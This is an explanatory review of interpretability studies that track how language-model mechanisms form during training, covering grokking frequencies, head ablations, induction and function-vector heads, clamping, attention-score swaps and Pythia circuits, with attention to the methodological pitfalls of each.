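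To answer this, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which places the number on a circle, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, using the standard angle-sum identities. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$, for example,

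$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

Finally, the output weights compute a score for every candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At $k=35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it clearly from the right one.

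Of the 56 distinct frequencies, the network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

### Restricted and excluded loss

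They then turned these ablations into two measures that they could compute at every checkpoint. To compute either one, they first used a two-dimensional Fourier transform to write the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the constant term and the terms for $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies.

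Excluded loss minus ordinary training loss is the ablation effect of the key frequencies. Restricted loss is closer to a test of sufficiency, since it measures how well the model does with only those frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on the training pairs because the model can get those right either by memorising them or by using the trigonometric algorithm. They expected memorised answers to be spread over the thousands of Fourier terms, so deleting a few would barely affect them. Excluded loss should therefore stay low while the model relies on memorisation and rise as it comes to rely on the algorithm.

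| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, removing the key frequencies makes almost no difference. During circuit formation, the model answers the training pairs as well as before but depends more and more on the key frequencies. This shift lasts 8,000 epochs, while training and test loss hardly change.

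Test accuracy lags behind because the memorising weights also affect pairs outside the training set, where they add essentially noise. Suppose that on one such pair the algorithm puts the right answer 3 logits ahead of its rivals, but the memorising weights add 5 logits to a wrong answer. The model gets the pair wrong, although it would get it right using the key frequencies alone. If the algorithm later contributes 6 logits and the noise has shrunk to 2, the model gets the pair right, so accuracy on it goes from 0 to 1 while the algorithm's contribution only doubles.

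The measurements fit this explanation. Accuracy with only the key frequencies rose before ordinary test accuracy did, and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply during cleanup, as expected if weight decay was removing the memorised solution. In a model trained without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the model never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a later theory in which a network has both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

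Both measures alter the logits directly, so no later layers can compensate for the ablation or malfunction because of it. This avoids several of the problems with ablating heads or neurons. However, the measures show only what the output contains, not which internal part produced it. Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the model's internals separately, in the finished model. Removing the ten directions of MLP activity that carry the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

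### Choosing the frequencies in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies from the weights of the finished model and then went back to the earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual way to build such measures. Because the method needs the finished model, nobody can compute the measures during a new run. Four other runs with different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, but the frequencies differed between runs, so the list from one run doesn't carry over to the next. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the change will happen.

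Choosing the frequencies in hindsight can also bias the curves, because it counts only those that the finished model uses. If an early checkpoint did part of the addition with a frequency that the model later dropped, restricted loss would discard that part and excluded loss would treat it as memorisation. This could easily happen, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete during training and that those which start out larger and better aligned tend to last. Even in Nanda and colleagues' finished model, the embedding held a sixth frequency that the later parts hardly used.

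They also describe a version that computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest, so it doesn't need the finished weights. They report that the curves look broadly similar, which suggests that choosing frequencies from the finished weights didn't create the trend. But this version still requires knowing that the model represents numbers as waves. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the particular task, though it acknowledges that they are harder to interpret.

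A random control would strengthen either version. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares removing the strongest frequencies with removing the same number at random, averaged over 20 draws per network. It also finds that networks trained in the usual way needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy, while networks trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3. A short list of the strongest frequencies would therefore miss more of the computation in the second group.

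The same difficulty arises with attention heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed two Pythia models through 22 checkpoints and used the last one to identify the head that attends to the previous token. Before that head formed, its weights did not reliably distinguish it from the others. A curve for a head chosen at the end of training can show when its influence grew, but it doesn't show that anyone could have picked that head in advance.

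Measures that don't require hindsight can also fail to give an early signal. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted both measures to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. The correct rule forms a checkerboard over the grid of inputs, so they knew in advance which part of the output to keep or remove. In four runs, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost all of a plateau lasting thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss.

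Yet the networks were changing during that time. Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs at different points on the plateau and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early on, larger changes in weight decay didn't consistently shift the timing by more or less. From roughly 4,000 epochs before generalisation, larger increases consistently brought it forward by more. A flat ablation curve can therefore mean that the feature isn't affecting the output yet, even though training is already moving steadily towards the point where it will.

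### Zeroing heads before, during and after a transition

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) studied a different kind of sudden improvement, in which a model first uses one part of its input and later learns to use another. Each six-character string $B$ has $K$ possible answers, and a two-character selector $z$ determines which is correct. A model that ignores the selector can at best assign equal probability to all $K$ answers, which gives a loss of $\log K$, or 2.30 nats (units of natural-log loss) for $K=10$ and 3.00 for $K=20$. The loss can fall to zero if the model uses the selector.

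The transformer had four layers with four heads each. Its loss fell to about $\log K$ within a few hundred steps, plateaued there for a long time, and then dropped quickly to near zero. The model improved on nearly all strings at around the same time. In a sample of 200 strings with $K=10$, there were none for which it answered more than 80% of the questions correctly halfway to the drop. By one and a half times the time it took to reach the drop, it answered more than 80% correctly for 99% of the strings.

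Sahasrabudhe zeroed each of the 16 heads separately at three points in training. Zeroing head 3 in the first layer (L0H3) had the largest effect each time.

| Increase in loss (nats) | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K=10$: L0H3 | 0.019 | 1.41 | 3.65 |
| $K=10$: other first-layer heads | at most 0.012 | 1.27–1.30 | 3.13–3.37 |
| $K=20$: L0H3 | 0.022 | 1.72 | 3.69 |
| $K=20$: other first-layer heads | at most 0.015 | 1.03–1.07 | 3.28–3.61 |

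Ablating second-layer heads during the transition raised the loss by only 0.10 to 0.14 nats. In Sahasrabudhe's interpretation, influence first concentrated in L0H3, the first head to specialise in passing on the selector, and then spread as the other first-layer heads became critical too.

The numbers support this much better for $K=20$ than for $K=10$. L0H3 accounts for 35% of the summed effects of the four first-layer heads during the $K=20$ transition and 26% afterwards, close to an even split of 25%. For $K=10$ its share is 27% at both points, so the four heads gained influence almost together. Most of the paper's results come from a single random seed, so the difference between the two cases could be due to chance.

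On the plateau before the transition, the model had already narrowed its predictions to the $K$ answers that belonged to each string. Only attention can carry that information from the string to the position of the answer, so some heads were already in use even though ablating one had a tiny effect. Several heads probably carried the information, so the model could lose any one of them.

If zeroing a head after the transition only stopped the model from using the selector, the loss should return to about 2.30 for $K=10$. Instead it rose by at least 3.13, so the ablated model did worse than one that had never learned to use the selector. Sahasrabudhe attributes the large effects to the heads' role in reading the input as a whole, but also warns that zeroing a head gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. HeSahasrabudhe says that replacing the head's output with its mean,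 or rescaling it, would give more faithful estimates, and leaves both to future work. Some of the rise from 1.41 to 3.65 may therefore reflect later layers becoming more sensitive to the zeros, rather than the model relying more on what L0H3 carries.

### Removing four heads together or one at a time

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, zeroed heads singly and as a group in a 51-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. Some training texts contained a sentence such as "The secret code is" followed by one of 512 codewords. The model had to retrieve that codeword when prompted for it later in the text.

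To choose heads without running ablations, Xu measured how varied each head's output was over 2,000 of these questions. This measure, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions that the outputs span. A head that produces the same output for every codeword scores close to 1. Between steps 400 and 1,000, as the model learned the task, the scores of four first-layer heads (3, 6, 14 and 15) rose from around 2 to more than 20. Xu later confirmed that these heads attend to where the codeword first appeared, much as induction heads do.

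Zeroing the four heads together had a large effect on retrieval accuracy at all three checkpoints:

| Heads removed | Step 800 | Step 4,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.843 | 0.995 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.396 | 0.151 | 0.173 |
| Matched control (heads 0, 1, 5 and 7) | 0.982 | 0.847 | – |
| All 16 first-layer heads | 0.135 | 0.129 | – |

At step 4,000, Xu also removed the four heads one at a time. Accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.831 without head 3, 0.807 without head 6, 0.772 without head 14 and 0.596 without head 15. From these figures alone, heads 3 and 6 would look almost irrelevant. However, the four separate drops add up to only 0.37, while removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.69.

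A single ablation measures what the model loses when one head is missing and the other three still work, while a joint ablation measures what it loses without all four. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the single effects suggests that the heads overlap, and Xu describes them as redundant.

However, accuracy can show the same pattern even when the heads do not overlap in function. Suppose each of four heads adds 1 to the logit of the right codeword, which needs 2.5 to win. Removing any one head leaves 3, so the answer is still right, but removing all four leaves 0. Ablating heads individually then has no effect on accuracy and ablating them together eliminates it, although no head duplicates or compensates for another. Logit differences would distinguish the two cases, because in this example the joint effect on the logit would equal the sum of the individual effects. For this model,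 Xu reports only accuracy and the general language-modelling loss.

Xu also concludes that no single head is sufficient for the task, but testing that would require keeping one head and removing the other three.

The trend over training depends partly on the intact model's accuracy, which dipped at step 4,000 and then recovered. Removing the four heads lowered accuracy by 0.59, 0.69 and 0.82 at successive checkpoints. As a share of intact accuracy, these drops were 60%, 82% and 83%, so nearly all of the relative increase came before step 4,000. The absolute drop grew after that because the intact model recovered, since accuracy without the four heads was slightly higher at step 10,000 than at step 4,000.

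The change between steps 800 and 4,000 looks more substantial. At step 800, removing the other twelve first-layer heads along with the four lowered accuracy from 0.396 to 0.135, so the twelve seem to have done part of the retrieval. By step 4,000, removing them too made almost no difference (0.151 against 0.129). Retrieval had apparently become more concentrated in the four heads, whereas in Sahasrabudhe's $K=20$ model influence spread out once the task was learned. The comparison is rough because removing all of a layer's heads does a lot of general damage. Xu reports single-head results only for step 4,000, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the overlap between the four heads grew or shrank.

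Removing the four matched control heads left retrieval accuracy unchanged but had other effects. At step 4,000, it raised the general language-modelling loss from 1.71 to 1.80, almost as much as removing the four retrieval heads did (1.82). It also improved accuracy on a harder version of the task, with longer gaps and distracting text, from 0.22 to 0.34. The control therefore supports only the claim that ordinary retrieval depends on the four retrieval heads and not on the control heads.

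A single set of random heads can also be a misleading control. In a separate test on Pythia-1B, Xu removed random heads matched by layer and measured accuracy on a copying task. The intact model scored 4%, but removing the first random set raised accuracy to 36%. Eight further sets gave an average of 8%, ranging from below 1% to 28%. If a training curve used only one random set at each checkpoint, the choice of heads alone could produce a trend in the control, or in the difference between the control and the ablation being tested.

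Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds, and the participation ratio picked out different heads in each run. In one of the other runs, it picked out four heads in the last two layers. Removing those lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, but removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 instead, which it had not picked out in that run, lowered accuracy to 0.251. In both runs the measure found heads that mattered, but in the second it missed others that mattered just as much. A study that follows only the heads chosen this way could mistake a shift of work to or from the missed heads for a change in how much the model relies on the computation itself.

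## Attention heads that copy earlier text

The four heads in Xu's story model found a codeword earlier in the text and repeated it. Language models trained on ordinary text develop heads, called induction heads, that do this for almost any token. They form early in training, just as models suddenly get better at using earlier text, so they were an obvious target for ablation at successive checkpoints.

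### From A B … A to B

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again. An induction head raises the logit of B as the next token. Like any attention head, it computes a query from the residual stream at each position and compares that query with the keys from the same position and every earlier one. Softmax turns the matches into attention scores that add up to 1. Each position also supplies a value, and the head's output is the average of these values, weighted by the scores.

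1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to the token just before it, and adds the information "A came before this" to B's residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that matches positions whose previous token was A.
3. The key at B now contains that information, so the head attends to B.
4. The value at B carries the identity of B. The head copies it to the position of the second A, which raises the logit of B.

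The same steps work for tokens that never appeared together in training. They need at least two layers, because in a one-layer model the key at B depends only on B, not on the token before it. Ablating the previous-token head can therefore disable an induction head that is itself intact.

### The abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. The study measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text, by comparing the average loss on the 50th token with that on the 500th. The in-context learning score here is the 50th-token loss minus the 500th-token loss, so losses of 3.0 and 2.6 nats give a score of 0.4. Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores are negative.

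In models with more than one layer, the score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, even in a model with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models did not develop induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

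To go beyond coincidence in time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at B can now include A without help from an earlier head. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the timing depends on how easily a model can link neighbouring tokens, though the change would also help any other mechanism that needs such a link.

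### Ablations in small models, correlations in large ones

In twelve small models, Olsson and colleagues also zeroed each head separately at each of 200 checkpoints. They first ran each input through the intact model and saved all the attention scores. They then ran it again with one head's output zeroed and every other head forced to use its saved scores. This removes what the head contributes to later values, but not its influence on where later heads attend. The method therefore misses almost all of a previous-token head's contribution to the induction heads that depend on it, since it mainly guides their attention.

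In the small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. Ablating most other heads raised the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This score can rise even when the model gets worse at both positions. If an ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.7 at the 500th, the score grows from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that copying can make up for the damage later in the text, where there is more to copy.

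| | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1–6 | 1–6 | 4–40 |
| Checkpoints per model | 200 | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| Ablated every head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Their rating of the evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The largest model had 13 billion parameters and 1,600 heads. Ablating each head at 14 checkpoints on the same 10,000 passages would have taken 224 million runs of the model. Without ablations, the case for large models rested mostly on timing, and two changes can easily seem simultaneous with so few checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues also point out a possible common cause. Models might first learn at this stage to use one layer's output in another, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together.

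The constant score doesn't show that the mechanism stayed constant either. A later checkpoint already predicts the 50th token better, so a further gain of 0.4 is probably harder and may require more than copying. Olsson and colleagues considered their claim better supported for the time of the abrupt change than for the end of training.

In a replication published with the paper, Redwood Research tested how well the simple description fits heads in two-layer models. The researchers replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating the head this avoided. Exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple version of the A B … A rule avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. Even the extended rule left about a quarter of that head's ablation effect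 unexplained.

Later ablations in larger models support the narrower claim that induction heads do the copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while zeroing equally many other heads had little effect. Results from ablating single heads vary more. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed each model's strongest induction head and found clear damage to copying in some small models but weak effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more.

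### Function-vector heads

Most people now use "in-context learning" in a second sense, to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt gives several worked examples, such as words followed by their opposites, and the model must complete a new one. Copying isn't enough, because the right answer may not appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads in their largest model that also helped with translation and simple pattern matching, so it was plausible that these heads supported few-shot tasks too.

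Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with another kind of head. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, for instance "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so that its examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task, $\bar a$, and measured the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

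$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \tilde x,\ a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the shuffled prompt. This is activation patching, so it tests sufficiency. They scored induction heads differently, by how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would copy in repeated random text.

The study covered seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the twelve models, none of the top 2% of heads by induction score were in the top 2% by function-vector score. The two scores were still correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector score. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector activity.

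Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated 1% to 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt. When they ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads, but less than ablating function-vector heads. They then repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models above one billion parameters, ablating induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. The two kinds had similar effects only in the smallest model.

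The design favours function-vector heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their causal effect on few-shot tasks, different from those in the final test, and chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Choosing heads by their effect will usually find ones with larger effects. But this can't easily explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

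The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with the earlier work. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Olsson and colleagues' claim about this loss difference therefore partly holds, but few-shot ability in larger models depends mainly on other heads. A discrepancy remains in models below 160 million parameters, where neither kind of removal changed the loss difference much more than random removal did. Olsson and colleagues had found their clearest effects in small models, though their strongest results came from models without MLPs.

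### Heads that begin as one kind and become the other

Yin and Steinhardt also computed both scores at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and strong function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had first scored highly for induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

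Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a simpler early stage that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the changing heads may do both jobs by the end of training and have lower induction scores only because their attention is more divided. They consider the second explanation harder to reconcile with their ablations, in which function-vector heads with low induction scores still mattered a great deal.

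Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models, so the scores don't measure how much few-shot performance relied on induction heads early in training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads were strong. Ablating the induction heads at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would show whether that early improvement depended on them.

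A head's contribution and the model's reliance on it can also change differently over training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words. A prompt might define *-or* for "big", *-um* for "one" and *-nak* for "many", and show *zud-or-um* as the word for one big thing. The correct form for "many big wugs" is then *wug-or-nak*, but copying the endings from the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

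At successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, Yang and colleagues picked the five heads that pushed most strongly toward the copied answer. The heads' direct contribution to the logits peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion training tokens and was about 0.02 to 0.05 nats at most checkpoints after 336 billion. Yet silencing the heads had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion. The two measures probably differ because the direct contribution leaves out the heads' effects through later layers.

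In this task the ablation effect of copying heads can also be negative. In Pythia-1.4B at step 4,000, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of 16 induction heads with outputs from other prompts. The share of correct endings, given the correct start of the word, rose from 2% to 36%, while replacing random heads left it at 2% or 3%. But even without the tendency to copy, the model still lacked the ability to combine the definitions, and it wrote the whole word correctly only 7% of the time, up from 3%.

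### Clamping a part throughout training

Ablating heads at checkpoints can't show whether function-vector heads need induction heads to develop, because that is a question about learning. Observing training closely has a similar limit. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* found that in two Pythia models, previous-token attention rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction followed in the same interval. This order is consistent with previous-token attention enabling induction, but doesn't establish it.

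In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training. Their small transformers had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two labeled images, followed by a third image of the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the third image's label. Labels changed at random between inputs, so the model had to copy the label from earlier in the input. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the model guessed between the two labels shown, and then jumped to almost 100%.

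In the finished model, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other second-layer head had almost no effect. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and several others also did well alone. Singh and colleagues then trained new models with only one second-layer head active. Every one learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads apparently speed up learning.

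To find out why the jump was abrupt, they used clamping, which fixes an activation at a chosen value at every training step while the rest of the model learns around it. A toy example shows how this differs from a test on checkpoints. Suppose a model must learn three numbers whose product is 1, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. This is a simplified version of the one that Singh and colleagues use. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

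$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.01, so it hardly moves until $b$ and $c$ have grown. The loss stays flat and then drops suddenly. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1 from the start, the rate is $1-a$, which starts at 0.9, and $a$ approaches 1 smoothly.

Now suppose we take checkpoints from the normal run and set $b$ and $c$ to 1 in each. The loss then depends only on $a$, but $a$ developed while $b$ and $c$ were still small, so the curve again shows a plateau and a sudden drop. This happens because $a$ could not grow quickly until $b$ and $c$ had grown, but the curve could be misread as showing that the model can learn $a$ only abruptly.

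Singh and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the steps of an induction head. When they clamped its attention to the correct label during training, the model learned to copy that label smoothly. When they supplied perfect copying instead, the loss still had a short plateau and a sudden drop. The loss curve became nearly smooth only when they also supplied the previous-token step. They conclude that the jump comes from three interacting parts, which pass on the previous token, match the query to it, and copy the label. When they corrected the attention at saved checkpoints rather than during training, copying also seemed to appear abruptly.

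Clamping also explained why some datasets delayed the jump. More image classes slowed only the matching part, and more labels slowed only the copying part. Such interactions would also explain why no special data seems to be needed when the change happens. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the training examples that most promoted induction heads were spread evenly over training, and the heads still formed when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the critical interval.

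Singh and colleagues first tried to supply a perfect first layer by borrowing weights from a trained model, but the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. Different runs store the same information in different directions, which is also a problem for frozen directions. They clamped activations instead, but one of their clamps separates information that a normal model stores together, which makes the task somewhat easier. A clamped run shows how the other parts learn when one part is perfect from the start, which never happens in ordinary training.

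Clamping also requires a new training run, and each step takes about three times as much computation as running a checkpoint. Singh and colleagues' runs took about seven minutes on a laptop, but training a large language model takes far longer. Suppressing induction heads during training can also fail because the model compensates. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the researchers reset the weights of induction heads as they formed, and the model ended up with more of them than usual. When they penalised the characteristic attention pattern instead, models still learned to repeat random sequences by attending to neighbouring positions.

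### Exchanging attention scores between checkpoints

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked what a model still lacked just before it acquired an ability. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds per size, on four tasks: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. For each task, they used a single prompt and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable.

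They then moved attention scores backward in training, from this checkpoint to the one just before it. If $S$ holds a head's attention scores in the earlier model and $V$ its values, the head's normal output is $SV$. Baherwani and colleagues replaced it with

$$S'V$$

where $S'$ comes from the later model on the same prompt. The values and all other weights remained those of the earlier model. They did this for one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much the exchange raised the probability of the correct token, and then exchanged the scores of the top 16 together.

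Many of the highest-ranked heads were attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Since attention scores must add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. Importing a sink pattern may raise the probability of the right answer simply by stopping the head from adding something unhelpful. Removing only the heads that already attended most to the first token left in others that were still turning into sinks, so Baherwani and colleagues discarded any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every position in the prompt between the two checkpoints.

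With attention sinks excluded, swapping the scores of 16 heads recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability, and swapping fewer heads recovered less. Some of the selected heads showed recognisable previous-token and copying patterns. The earlier model could evidently already do much of the remaining computation once its attention went to the right positions. The same ability appeared at widely different times across seeds, and some small models never learned to copy the string. All ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did, and larger models generally learned it sooner.

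Attention scores are convenient to exchange between checkpoints because they are weights over text positions, which a rotation of the residual stream doesn't affect. But they also carry the results of earlier computation: an induction head's scores depend on the output of a previous-token head, so inserting the later checkpoint's scores supplies the results of both heads. The exchange therefore shows that the new patterns are nearly sufficient, but not that each selected head was itself the obstacle.

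The choice of heads also calls for caution, because sixteen heads are 4% of those in Pythia-410M but a third of those in Pythia-70M, and Baherwani and colleagues chose them for their effect on the same prompt. They did check whether the choice carried over to other copying prompts. In seven runs of Pythia-410M, the lists for two prompts shared between two and ten heads, with an average of about six, where chance would give one or two. Because of the sink filter, the experiment also can't rule out a real contribution from heads that learned to switch off.

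Sinks can also distort ordinary ablation curves, because they often form long after the heads of interest. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that OLMo 1B had induction heads after 23 billion training tokens, while the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. Induction heads that became sinks lost their causal role in copying. A sink's output probably varies little with the text, so zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, could show a rising effect unrelated to copying.

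Baherwani and colleagues tested whether attention patterns also hold back learning by training models on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern and biasing their attention toward it throughout training. On one task with a long input, ordinary models made no progress in 10,000 steps, while models with the bias began to improve after about 100. Longer inputs delayed learning only in models without the bias. These patterns depended only on position, whereas an induction head must respond to the content of the text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied induction heads in a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the time until one emerged grew with the square of the input's length.

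## Circuits in the Pythia language models

A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Even simple copying takes two kinds of attention head working in sequence, and most tasks take more. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced the circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models. Individual heads gained and lost roles, but the steps of the computation stayed much the same. The effect of ablating a head may therefore fall because another head has taken over its role, even though the model still performs the same computation.

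### The heads behind indirect object identification

Indirect object identification is the best understood of the four tasks. The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found 26 attention heads that account for most of GPT-2 small's ability to do this, and sorted them into seven kinds.

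| Kind of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and passes on its position |
| Previous-token, induction | Together pass on the same information by the A B … A route |
| S-inhibition | At the last position, attends to the second "John" and turns the name movers away from John (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | At the last position, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
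| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers are removed |

To check the list, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, taking the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three different names instead of a repeated one. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone kept 87% of it. This kind of score is called faithfulness.

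A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If two copies of a circuit run in parallel and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only one copy will get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared how the two performed. For random sets of heads, the results were close. But an automated search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit was incomplete.

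Tigges and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia similar to the one in GPT-2 small, except for the effect of its copy-suppression heads. These heads lower the logit of a word that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already about to predict. In GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of the repeated name.

### Scoring edges and testing the circuit

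Tigges and colleagues treated each model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges connect each node's output to the inputs of later nodes. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version that had a different correct answer or, in the greater-than task, made invalid answers more likely.

| Task | Prompt | Corrupted twin | Prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a drink to" | "… Mary gave a drink to" | 70 | Logit difference |
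| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | A name of the other gender | 70 | Logit difference |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | The first year ends in 01 | 200 | Probability difference |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 | Probability difference |

They scored edges with integrated gradients, multiplying the change in the earlier node's output by the average gradient at the later node's input. The score estimates how much the loss would change if only that later node received the earlier node's output from the twin.

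The scores only rank the edges. To test a circuit, Tigges and colleagues ran the normal prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the twin. They looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \ge 0.8$$

Here $F(M)$ is the model's average score on the task and $F(C)$ the circuit's. They allowed at most 5% of the model's edges.

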